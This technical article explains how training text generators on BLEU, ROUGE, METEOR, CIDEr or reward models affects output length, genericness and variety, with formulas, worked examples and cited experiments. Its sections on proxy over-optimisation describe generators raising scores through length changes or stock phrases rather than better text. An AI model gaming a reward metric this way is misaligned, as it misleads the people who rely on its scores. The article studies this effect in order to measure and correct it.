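# Training text generators on BLEU and other proxy scores: effects on output length and genericness

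## Text generators, automatic scores and training on whole outputs

Sequence-level training means training a text generator on a score for its whole output. A text generator here is a neural network that turns an input into text, such as a German sentence into an English one, a photograph into a caption, a news story into a headline, or a message into a reply. The score usually comes from a program that compares the output with a text that a person wrote for the same input. The best-known program, BLEU, dates from 2002 and began as a quick check on machine translation. It counts the word sequences that the output shares with the human text. In the mid-2010s researchers began to use BLEU and similar programs as training targets for neural generators, and the scores went up. It is less clear that the texts improved, because a generator can also raise its score by writing shorter or longer outputs,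 or by using phrases that fit almost any input.

### Writing one token at a time

These generators are autoregressive. They produce one token (a word or a piece of a word), add it to the text so far, and compute the next token from the result. The probability of a whole output y for an input x is therefore a product, which Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, a survey of the field, take as the starting point for translation and summarisation alike:

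p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, x)

The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and the text stops when the model produces it. Training can therefore shift output length by changing how likely the model is to choose this token, just as it can for any other token.

Cross-entropy training, the ordinary supervised method, trains a model to predict each next word of a human-written text. At each position the model receives the human's words so far, and the training step raises the probability of the human's next word. The loss is the sum of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave that word. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) reports the effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. On one of the paper's data sets,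 an untrained model had a perplexity near 10,000, about the size of the vocabulary, and a good trained model had a perplexity of 50.

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible text, and a decoding method then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. This takes little compute, but a likely first word can lead to an unlikely sentence, so the result may not be the most probable text overall. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial texts and extends all of them. It typically adds a BLEU point or two, according to Ranzato and colleagues, and the compute required grows in proportion to k. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs on one input give different texts.

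The decoding method alone can change how repetitive the output looks. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, compared greedy decoding with beam search, using a beam width of 200, for a model that replied to Twitter messages. Greedy decoding produced 0.148 different word pairs per generated word, and beam search produced 0.107. BLEU was slightly higher for greedy decoding (4.51 against 4.31). Two training methods are therefore comparable only if they use the same decoding.

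### Two reasons for training on whole outputs

Ranzato and colleagues gave two reasons for going beyond cross-entropy, one of which they named exposure bias. The model is trained to continue text written by people, but in use it continues its own text. A single odd word puts it in a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction less reliable, and the errors accumulate.

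An earlier remedy, from *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, was to feed the model some of its own predictions during training, rarely at first and then more often, but the target was still the next word of the human text. Ranzato and colleagues point out that if the human text is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", this method trains it to write "walk" again.

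Researchers still disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites work that links it to hallucination in translation, and other work that questions how large it is in open-ended writing. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found that it considerably reduced quality in models that generate audio tokens, but noted experimental evidence that it may do little harm to text models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), however, describes errors accumulating in a small modern language model trained only on text from a larger one.

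*DistillLens* (2026) quantifies the effect for a student model that imitates a teacher. Let R(l) be the student's total divergence from the teacher over l tokens of its own writing, and ε(l) its average divergence per step when the teacher supplies the preceding text. The excess error is (R(l) − lε(l)) / lε(l), which is zero when the student diverges no more after its own prefixes than after the teacher's.

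Even where exposure bias is large, it is only a reason for training on the model's own samples, not for using BLEU as the reward.

That case rests on the other reason, the mismatch between loss and metric. Cross-entropy training lowers a loss on single next tokens, but researchers rank the finished systems by a score on whole outputs, and the best settings for one need not be best for the other. Ranzato and colleagues tested this on headline writing, using about 179,000 pairs of a news story's first sentence and its headline. They trained one model by cross-entropy and two more by MIXER, their own sequence-level method, with different rewards. ROUGE-2, another overlap metric, counts shared word pairs.

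| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER, rewarded with ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER, rewarded with BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Each reward produced the best result on its own metric. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that optimising the metric used at test time matters. ROUGE-2 and BLEU are both supposed to measure the quality of the same headlines, but the middle row shows that training on ROUGE-2 pushed BLEU well below the level reached by ordinary training. This suggests that at least one of the two scores changed for reasons that had little to do with headline quality.

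### What the scores compare

BLEU mainly measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of one to four tokens) that also occur in the human reference, and it lowers the score of an output shorter than its reference. ROUGE, which is common in summarisation, usually measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. METEOR matches single words, including those that share a stem or are synonyms. It combines precision with recall and lowers the score when the matched words are in a scattered order. CIDEr, designed for image captions, compares a caption with several human ones for the same image and gives little weight to n-grams that are common in the captions of many images, so "a man" counts for less than "a unicycle".

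A good answer in different words does badly on all four, though METEOR forgives a synonym.

None of the four scores can serve directly as a training loss. Gradient training requires knowing how a tiny change in each parameter would change the result, but these scores are computed from a finished list of tokens. A tiny change in the model's probabilities either leaves the tokens and the score unchanged, or replaces one token with another and makes the score jump. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Sampling the tokens doesn't help, because ordinary back-propagation cannot pass through a random draw.

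The score of a model's output does not vary smoothly with the model's parameters, so the usual workaround is to maximise the average score over all the texts the model might produce, weighted by their probability, which does. Nobody can compute this average exactly, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word texts. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, estimates the average's gradient from samples. It draws a text, scores it, and makes that text more probable if the score is above a reference level (the baseline) and less probable if it is below. The algorithm uses only the number that the scorer returns, so it works with any scorer.

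Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by replacing the discrete choice of a token with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested one such model in *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text generators, and it produced no meaningful sentences.

### From MIXER to reward models

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work on its own. A model that starts by producing random words almost never produces a text that scores well, so it has nothing to learn from, and their runs never converged in reasonable time. MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) therefore starts from a model already trained with cross-entropy. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three tokens of each output and cross-entropy to the rest. After every few passes through the data, it extends REINFORCE to another two or three tokens, until it covers the whole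 text.

With greedy decoding, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions. It also raised ROUGE-2 on headlines. On two of the three tasks, the cross-entropy model scored lower even with beam search. In each task, MIXER had been trained to increase the same score that improved.

Later work mostly tried to reduce the noise in REINFORCE's estimates. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a second network, the critic, to predict the score that each possible next token would lead to. The critic could read the human reference because the generator doesn't need the critic after training. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, dropped the learned estimate and used the score of the model's own greedy output as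 the baseline. This method, SCST, raised the best CIDEr result on the evaluation server for COCO, the standard captioning data set, from 104.9 to 114.7.

Reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences, then replaced the overlap metric as the scorer in training large language models. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as the de facto method for tuning language models, whether towards human preference or towards correct answers in reasoning tasks.

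### Proxies and over-optimisation

BLEU, CIDEr and reward models are proxies, measurable scores that stand in for a quality that is harder to measure, such as whether readers find a translation accurate or a reply worthwhile. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a proxy after the quality it stands for has stopped improving or started to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a higher proxy must come with a strictly lower true reward. It calls this an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The broader definition fits the older literature better, because in many of those experiments human ratings stayed flat while the score rose.

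Over-optimisation is easy to mistake for ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. A held-out test set catches overfitting, but it doesn't catch a generator that has learned to raise its BLEU score in general, since the score rises on new examples too. Detecting that requires a separate measure of quality, which in practice has mostly meant asking people.

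### Length, genericness and variety

Output length, genericness across inputs, and lack of variety among samples for one input are separate properties, though discussions of what goes wrong when training on a proxy score often conflate them. A captioner that writes a distinct, detailed caption for each photograph is not generic, but it has no variety if it always gives the same photograph the same caption. If a chatbot picks at random from fifty stock replies, its replies to any one message vary a lot but are entirely generic. Either system's outputs could be short or long.

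Kirk and Mediratta make the same distinction between per-input and cross-input diversity. They found that language models tuned by reinforcement learning on human preferences scored lower on both than models with supervised training alone. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that low variety is not always a fault, since ten answers to a question about the capital of France should agree.

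Length is the simplest to measure. Reporting the mean number of tokens per output is enough, preferably alongside the mean length of the human references.

Measuring genericness requires one output for each of many inputs. The most direct measure is the share of outputs that are stock phrases. Li and colleagues found that four strings, among them "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the replies of a model trained on film subtitles. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know". This model was trained on cross-entropy alone, so generic replies can occur without BLEU rewards. A case against the rewards would therefore have to show that they make replies more generic. The measure's weakness is that someone has to draw up the list of phrases.

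Li and colleagues also introduced distinct-n, which needs no list. It is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. They divided by the total to avoid favouring long outputs, but this overcorrects and penalises them, because repeated n-grams in a longer text raise the total without raising the number of different ones. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that distinct-n falls steeply with length even when the words come from one fixed distribution.

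Distinct-1 falls as the number of words grows, even if the way they are chosen stays the same. If C words are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V, the expected number of different words is V[1 − ((V−1)/V)^C]. Dividing by C gives distinct-1. With V = 30,522, the vocabulary size that Liu and colleagues used, it is about 0.98 for 1,000 words, 0.85 for 10,000 and 0.29 for 100,000. A reward that shortens outputs will therefore tend to raise distinct-n by itself, and can make a generator look more varied when its outputs have only become shorter.

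Liu and colleagues propose expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), which divides the number of different words by that expected number. In one of their comparisons, two dialogue systems tied on distinct-1, but EAD and human raters both ranked the one with longer replies higher. Over ten systems on everyday dialogue, using EAD raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62, but on film subtitles it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. EAD still fell with length on Twitter data. Cutting all outputs to the same total number of tokens is a cruder way to control for length.

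Measuring **variety** for one input requires several samples from that input. Self-BLEU, which Zhu and colleagues introduced, computes BLEU for each sample with all the other samples as references and averages the scores, so a high value means little variety. They applied it to collections of sentences generated without any input. For a generator with inputs, one computes Self-BLEU among the samples for each input and then averages over inputs, because pooling outputs for different inputs would measure genericness again. The number of samples has to stay fixed, since more references give more chances of a match. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that the computation grows with the square of that number.

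In Zhu and colleagues' tests, LeakGAN had the best BLEU against held-out human text, scoring 0.355 on four-token sequences compared with 0.305 for plain likelihood training. But its self-BLEU, which is higher when a model's outputs are more alike, was 0.848 compared with 0.583. The BLEU scores alone would suggest an improvement without showing that LeakGAN's outputs were less varied.

Self-BLEU, distinct-n and EAD all measure surface forms, so they count paraphrases of one idea as variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from Olmo 3, an open language model, at successive stages of training. For the version trained to reason before answering, EAD on short stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final one, while the average distance in meaning between the stories, computed from sentence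 embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all 15 tasks, this version lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning, which is cross-entropy training on example answers, and regained about 4 points in the reinforcement learning that followed. A lack of variety in a finished model is therefore weak evidence against its reward unless someone also measured the model's variety just before reinforcement learning began.

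## How BLEU and similar scores reward or punish length

BLEU multiplies n-gram precision by a brevity penalty, and the two push output length in opposite directions. Stopping before the part the model is unsure of tends to raise the share of n-grams that match the reference, but the brevity penalty lowers the score if the output is too short. The details that determine the balance between them matter little when BLEU is used to rank finished translation systems, but they matter a lot when it is used as the reward for a single sentence.

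### The formula

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Each pₙ is a clipped precision, the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference. Clipping limits the number of matches for an n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" once, the output "the the the the" has p₁ = 1/4, not 1. The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is zero if any of them is zero.

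BP is the brevity penalty. For an output of c tokens and a reference of r tokens,

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies an output's score by 0.895 if the output is 90% of the reference length, by 0.651 at 70%, and by 0.368 at 50%. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so an overlong output gets no bonus. Extra length instead lowers the n-gram precisions, because every surplus n-gram increases a denominator.

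When a sentence has several references, the reference length r depends on which convention is used. *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, by Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, describes three conventions. The original BLEU uses the reference closest in length to the output, a version from NIST (the US standards institute) uses the shortest, and one could also use the average length. The shortest-reference rule becomes more lenient towards short outputs as references are added. Under the closest-length rule, shortening an output can remove its penalty. With references of 10 and 14 tokens, a 13-token output has a brevity penalty of 0.926, but cutting it to 11 tokens removes the penalty.

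### From a test set to one sentence

BLEU's designers meant it to score a whole test set. It adds up the matches, n-gram totals and lengths over all sentences before computing the precisions and the brevity penalty. But policy-gradient training needs a score for each output. In *TensorBLEU*, which describes a fast implementation of BLEU for use during training, Filipek (2025) argues that a single score for a batch gives only a weak, averaged signal.

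Zero counts are common in single sentences. "I will meet my sister at the station" is a fair paraphrase of "I am going to the station to meet my sister", but the two share no run of four tokens. Its p₄ and BLEU are therefore both zero, the same as for a string of random words. If every sample for an input scores zero, REINFORCE gets no learning signal from that input.

When BLEU is computed separately for each sentence, a long output can no longer offset a short one. Suppose two sentences each have a ten-token reference, and a system writes 7 tokens for one and 13 for the other. Corpus-level BLEU applies no brevity penalty, because the outputs and the references both total 20 tokens. Sentence-level BLEU multiplies the short output's precision by 0.651 and gives the long output no bonus for its extra tokens.

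Chiang and colleagues consider it a flaw that corpus-level BLEU pools lengths across sentences. When they let one translation system leave out whole sentences, it dropped 8–10% of its input without a significant fall in BLEU. They propose capping each output's length at that of its reference before summing, so that a long output can't make up for a short one. A per-sentence reward also prevents this, but it discourages the system from making any output longer than its reference.

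### A sentence that stops early

The table gives scores for five outputs against the ten-token reference "i am going to the station to meet my sister". The last column uses a common form of smoothing, which adds one to the matches and to the totals for n > 1.

| Output | Tokens | BP | BLEU | Smoothed BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i am going to the station | 6 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| i am going to the station to | 7 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
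| i am going to the station to buy | 8 | 0.779 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
| i am going to the station to buy some | 9 | 0.895 | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| i am going to the station to buy some bread | 10 | 1 | 0.639 | 0.672 |

Every n-gram in the seven-token fragment appears in the reference, so its score is just the brevity penalty. The complete sentence gets the journey right and the purpose wrong. It has no brevity penalty, but its precisions are 7/10, 6/9, 5/8 and 4/7. Their geometric mean is 0.639, so plain BLEU ranks the fragment higher. Adding the wrong word "buy" to the fragment raises its score slightly, because the smaller brevity penalty more than offsets the lower precision. Further wrong words lower the score.

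Smoothing changes the complete sentence's precisions to 7/10, 7/10, 6/9 and 5/8, which raises its score to 0.672. The seven-token fragment stays at 0.651 because its precisions are already 1, so the complete sentence now scores higher. The fragment ending in "to buy some" still has the highest smoothed score in the table, which can happen because BLEU has no term for whether a sentence is finished.

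The incentive to stop is weak in this example, however. Stopping after seven tokens scores 0.651, the wrong ending scores 0.639, and the exact ending would score 1. If those are the only possibilities, continuing has the higher expected score once the probability of the exact ending is above about 3.5%. In translation, the source sentence usually makes the exact ending much more likely than that, but in open conversation the probability of a particular three-word ending may well be lower.

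### What smoothing does to length

Smoothing removes the zero counts. Adding one to the n-gram counts for n > 1 raises the score of the paraphrase about meeting a sister from 0 to 0.285, which is still less than half the score of the truncated sentence "i am going to the station to".

*A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) tested seven smoothing methods, from replacing zero counts with a small constant to averaging each match count with those for neighbouring n-gram lengths. One method the paper introduced replaces zero counts with smaller values when the output is shorter, because dividing by fewer n-grams would otherwise inflate precision. For translations into English, all seven methods raised the rank correlation between sentence-level BLEU and human judgements, from 0.165 to between 0.224 and 0.236, which is still low.

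A smoothed score that agrees better with human judgments can still reward the wrong length. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, studied this in statistical machine translation, the approach that preceded neural networks. These systems rank candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, including a language model score and a per-word penalty, and tuning sets the weights.

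Pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO) is a tuning method that trains the system to prefer whichever of two candidates for the same sentence has the higher BLEU+1. BLEU+1 is sentence-level BLEU with one added to the matches and totals for every n-gram length, including single words. MERT, an older method, maximises BLEU over the whole tuning set. A third method, MIRA, normally scores each sentence together with running totals from recent sentences, which approximates corpus-level BLEU.

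Nakov and colleagues tuned Arabic–English systems with each method and measured the ratio of output length to reference length on the tuning data. The last two columns use the same two sets of talks, with the tuning and test sets swapped.

| Method and objective | News and web text, four references | Talks, one reference | Talks, sets exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
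| PRO, BLEU+1 with r + 1 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| PRO, corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| MIRA, corpus-level BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT, corpus-level BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

Changing the objective changed the output length with both PRO and MIRA. PRO produced translations of the right length when it optimised corpus-level BLEU, and MIRA produced short ones when it optimised BLEU+1. MIRA's were not quite as short as PRO's, so Nakov and colleagues attribute part of the bias to PRO itself. GRPO, an optimiser used in current training, also has a length bias of its own.

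Their explanation has two parts. First, sentence-level scoring ignores the total length, so running slightly over the reference counts against a sentence even when the output for the whole test set is too short, and small shortfalls add up. Second, BLEU+1 smooths only the precisions. It adds a matching n-gram to the output, which implies that the reference also has one more n-gram and should be a word longer, but the brevity penalty still uses the old reference length.

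Smoothing helped the longer output in the worked example because the fragment already had perfect precision and could gain nothing. Real candidates usually contain errors at every length, and at equal precision the added count helps a short output more. For example, 2 matches out of 4 become 3 out of 5, or 0.60, while 4 out of 8 become 5 out of 9, or 0.56.

The simplest fix is to use r + 1 in the brevity penalty as well. In the worked example, BLEU+1 gives the seven-token fragment 0.651 and the complete sentence 0.679. With r + 1, the scores become 0.565 and 0.614, which widens the gap between them. In the experiments, this fix raised test BLEU by 0.20, 0.04 and 0.65 points on the three data sets.

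Other fixes were less reliable. Letting the brevity penalty rise above 1, which rewards long outputs, raised BLEU by 0.36 on news and web text. On the talks, it lengthened output to 1.024 times the reference length, and BLEU fell by 0.71. Combining this bonus with a rescaled reference length and a more elaborate smoothing method produced extremely long translations and lowered BLEU by seven points on the news and web data.

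The original outputs were only 2–5% too short, and Nakov and colleagues judged the fixes by BLEU without asking readers. Their experiments are good evidence of what BLEU rewards, but they don't show that readers would have noticed the difference.

Chen and Cherry found that smoothing mattered much less in tuning. They maximised expected sentence-level BLEU with each of their seven smoothing methods and with no smoothing, and saw no significant differences in test BLEU for systems with few features. With nearly 7,000 features some differences were significant, but on one of the four test sets the unsmoothed score did best. They weighted each sentence by its reference length, which emphasises long sentences, where one extra count changes little. This may explain much of the disagreement with Nakov and colleagues. Chen and Cherry's tables report BLEU but not output lengths, so a small drift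 in length could have gone unnoticed.

### The references and sentences used for tuning

If smoothing causes the short translations, the effect should be largest for short sentences, which have the smallest n-gram counts. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, tested this by tuning on the shortest, middle or longest half of the sentences. With PRO, the ratio of output to reference length rose with the length of the source sentences used for tuning (correlation 0.67). Systems tuned on short sentences produced translations slightly shorter than the reference.

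With MERT, the verbosity of the output instead followed that of the references. Guzmán and colleagues define verbosity as the number of target words per source word, which depends partly on the human translator's style. Across tuning sets, the verbosity of MERT's output had a correlation of 0.980 with that of the references, compared with 0.44 for PRO. Optimising corpus-level BLEU thus trains a system to match the wordiness of its tuning references, and the system carries this over to new text whether or not it suits that text.

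Nakov and Vogel (2017), in *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation*, used the dependence on sentence length as a remedy. These are the Arabic–English results for PRO with a single reference:

| Tuning sentences | Output / reference length | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest half | 0.894 | 27.44 |
| All | 0.934 | 28.88 |
| Longest half | 0.969 | 29.51 |
| All, with r + 1 in the brevity penalty | 0.962 | 29.43 |

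Tuning on only the longest half of the sentences worked about as well as correcting the formula. Of the subsets Nakov and Vogel compared, the longest half had the mix of genres least similar to the test set's, so a closer genre match does not explain the result. The penalty per word fell as the tuning sentences got longer, but other weights also changed, including one that governs word order, so the translations differed in more than length.

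With four references, the same comparison ranged only from 0.961 for the shortest half to 0.980 for the longest. When there are several references, one is usually close in length to the system's output, and the closest-length rule compares the output with that one, which hides much of the problem. But many data sets used for sequence-level training have just one reference per input.

### ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr-D

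Other overlap metrics treat length differently. Single-word ROUGE recall is m/r, where m is the number of matched words and r is the reference length. The formula does not include the output length c, so an extra word can raise recall but never lower it. A generator rewarded only for recall therefore gains by writing more until something else limits its length.

ROUGE F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does include c. For single words it equals 2m/(c + r). Adding a word increases the denominator by 1 and, if the word matches, the numerator by 2, so it raises the expected score when its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. A word with a 25% chance of matching raises the expected score at an F1 of 0.4 but lowers it at 0.6. Training on F1 therefore encourages longer outputs more in a weak model than in a strong one.

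The original METEOR gives recall nine times the weight of precision. If we count only exact single-word matches and ignore the penalty for scattered matches, the score is 10m/(c + 9r), where m is the number of matches, c is the output length and r is the reference length. An extra word raises the expected score if its chance of matching exceeds a tenth of the current score. At a score of 0.4, this threshold is 4%, compared with 20% for ROUGE F1.

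Tuning results match this arithmetic. Guzmán and colleagues cite reports of "pathological verbosity" in systems tuned with MERT on METEOR. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (Way, 2018) describes the same preference for long output but traces it to METEOR's penalty for scattered matches, whose settings differed by language. Fixing that penalty during tuning gave better results on both BLEU and METEOR. Tuning on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, favoured shorter output because extra words usually mean extra edits. Reward models trained on human preferences also often favour long output.

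CIDEr-D, the version of CIDEr that captioning researchers usually use as a reward, penalises a difference in length in either direction. It multiplies the similarity between the output and each reference by

exp(−(c − r)² / (2 × 6²))

The CIDEr-D length term penalizes small differences from the reference length only slightly, so it has little effect on whether a caption should run one word longer. A caption one word off the reference length keeps 0.986 of its similarity, one three words off keeps 0.882, and one six words off keeps 0.607. The penalty depends only on the difference in word count, so three missing words reduce similarity by the same factor for a ten-word reference as for a thirty-word one. BLEU's brevity penalty would multiply the score in the ten-word case by 0.651.

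CIDEr-D's n-gram weights also affect length, because an unmatched rare n-gram lowers the similarity more than an unmatched common one. When it is unclear which object an image shows, adding "on a" to the caption therefore risks a smaller loss of score than naming an object. This can favour captions that break off after such words.

In the worked example, ROUGE recall for single words is 0.70 for both the seven-token fragment and the complete sentence about bread. The fragment scores higher on ROUGE F1 (0.82 against 0.70) and slightly higher on METEOR (0.72 against 0.70). METEOR tends to give long outputs higher scores, but the complete sentence doesn't benefit because none of its three added words matches the reference. A recall-heavy score rewards extra words that have some chance of matching, and these are often common words.

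### The length a model starts from

The same reward can lengthen one model's outputs and shorten another's. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) measured the output lengths of neural translation models trained with ordinary cross-entropy. With a beam of 10, outputs were 0.90 times the reference length for Russian–English, 0.95 for German–English, 0.94 for French–English and 1.03 for English–French.

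Translations fall further short of the reference length as the beam widens. Each added token can only lower a text's total probability, so a long correct translation may be less probable than an empty one. Greedy decoding rarely finds the empty translation, because ending the text is seldom the most probable first step, but a wide beam keeps it as a candidate. With a beam of 1,000, the Russian–English model's output was 0.31 times the reference length, and 37.3% of its translations were empty. A model's starting output length therefore depends partly on the decoder.

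When a model's outputs total 0.90 times the reference length, the brevity penalty cuts the corpus-level BLEU score by about a tenth, so training on BLEU can immediately raise the score by lengthening outputs. At a ratio of 1.03, no brevity penalty applies, and the model can gain precision by shortening its outputs.

Murray and Chiang showed how much BLEU can gain from length alone. They left the translation model unchanged and added a constant bonus per word during decoding, tuned to bring output closer to the reference length. For Russian–English, BLEU rose from 24.9 to 26.5 as the ratio of output to reference length went from 0.90 to 0.98. For English–French, where output was already long enough, the bonus raised the ratio to 1.05 and BLEU fell from 25.8 to 25.5.

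Whether training makes outputs longer or shorter therefore depends on the metric, its smoothing, the references and the length of the model's outputs before training. A gain of one or two points after training on BLEU is hard to interpret without output lengths, and it is fairer to compare against a cross-entropy model whose output length has already been corrected.

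## The self-critical policy gradient, step by step

BLEU gives a whole text a single score, and training has to turn that score into a change in the probability of each token. Self-critical sequence training (SCST) does this by comparing a sampled output's score with the greedy output's score. Later methods, including GRPO, differ from SCST mainly in what they compare a sample with and how they scale the result.

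### REINFORCE and the baseline

Let r(y) be the score of a text y and p(y | x) its probability under the model. Training tries to raise the average score

J = Σ p(y | x) r(y),

where the sum runs over every possible text. The score of a given text does not depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient is Σ r(y) ∇p(y | x). Since ∇p equals p ∇log p, this is again an average over the model's own texts, which samples can estimate:

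∇J = Σ p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x) = E[r(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

REINFORCE therefore samples a text y, computes the gradient of its log-probability, and multiplies that gradient by the text's score, r(y). On average, the result equals the gradient of the expected score. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token, and r(y) multiplies every term.

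A single sample gives a very noisy estimate. BLEU is never negative, so in this raw form the update pushes up every sampled text that scores above zero, including bad ones, and good texts win only because their pushes are larger. Subtracting a baseline b from the score reduces the noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the part that involves b vanishes:

E[b ∇log p(y | x)] = b Σ ∇p(y | x) = b ∇(Σ p(y | x)) = b ∇1 = 0

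The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires only that the baseline b not depend on the sampled text.

Suppose a model can write only two texts, each with probability 0.5, and they score 0.6 and 0.5. Training pushes the first text's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, up or down. Without a baseline, the push is +0.30 when the model samples the first text and −0.25 when it samples the second, which averages 0.025. With a baseline of 0.5, the pushes are +0.05 and 0. The average is still 0.025, but the standard deviation falls from 0.275 to 0.025.

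### The self-critical update

SCST uses the score of the greedy output as b. The greedy output depends on the input and on the current parameters but not on the sample, so the proof holds. Rennie and colleagues chose it partly because a sample then gains probability only if it beats what the model would produce in use. For the sampled token at each position, the gradient of the loss on its logit is

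(r(sample) − r(greedy)) × (p − 1),

where p is the token's probability. For every other token in the vocabulary, that token's own p takes the place of (p − 1).

Suppose the sample scores 0.6, the greedy output scores 0.5, and the sampled token had probability 0.3. The gradient for that token's logit is 0.1 × (0.3 − 1) = −0.07. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the logit goes up. If the only alternatives were two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, their gradients would be +0.05 and +0.02, and their logits would go down. Moving the three logits by these amounts would raise the sampled token's probability from 0.300 to 0.324.

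If the sample had scored 0.4 instead, every sign would flip. The sampled token would lose probability, and the alternatives' logits would rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The logit of a token with probability 0.99 hardly changes when the model samples it, since p − 1 is −0.01. If the sample and the greedy output are identical, nothing changes, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one output learns little from further samples.

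### One credit for the whole text

Every token in the sample receives the same credit, r(sample) − r(greedy). If a caption scores well despite one wrong word, the update makes that word more probable along with the rest. Gao, Wang and colleagues object in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning* (2019) that this treats all tokens as equal contributors. The updates are still right on average, because a bad word also appears in samples that score badly, but it takes many samples for the errors to cancel.

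The model learns length only through the end-of-text token, which receives this credit like any other token. In the earlier example about the station, BLEU gave 0.651 to the fragment "i am going to the station to" and 0.639 to the complete sentence about buying bread. If the greedy output is the complete sentence and the model samples the fragment, the credit is +0.012. Suppose the end token had probability 0.1 after "to". Its gradient is 0.012 × (0.1 − 1), or about −0.011, and the model becomes slightly more likely to stop there. A sample with the exact ending would get a credit of 0.361, about thirty times as much, and would make stopping there less likely.

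The usual CIDEr computation ignores the end token, but Gao and colleagues counted it as a word when computing the credit for the last part of a caption. A caption that breaks off after "on a" then ends with an n-gram that complete human captions hardly ever contain, which should discourage such endings.

Gao and colleagues' main change was to give separate credit to each token or short run of tokens. They had the model complete the caption from successive points, scored the completions, and credited each run with the change in score. SCST is the special case in which the run is the whole caption. On COCO, cross-entropy training gave a CIDEr of 102.1, SCST 112.7, and per-token credit 115.1 or 115.4, depending on how the model completed the captions. Rennie and colleagues had tried two similar refinements and found no significant gain. Even in Gao and colleagues' results, the cruder whole-caption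 credit gives about four fifths of the improvement over cross-entropy training.

### The captioning experiments of 2016

Rennie and colleagues trained on 113,287 COCO images with five human captions each, and kept 5,000 images for validation and 5,000 for testing. An image-recognition network encoded each picture, and a recurrent network wrote the caption from a vocabulary of 10,096 words. The simplest captioner, FC-2K, received one vector for the whole picture, while the attention models could weight different regions as they wrote each word. They trained every model first with cross-entropy and then with SCST, using CIDEr-D as the reward and a tenth of the initial learning rate for the SCST stage.

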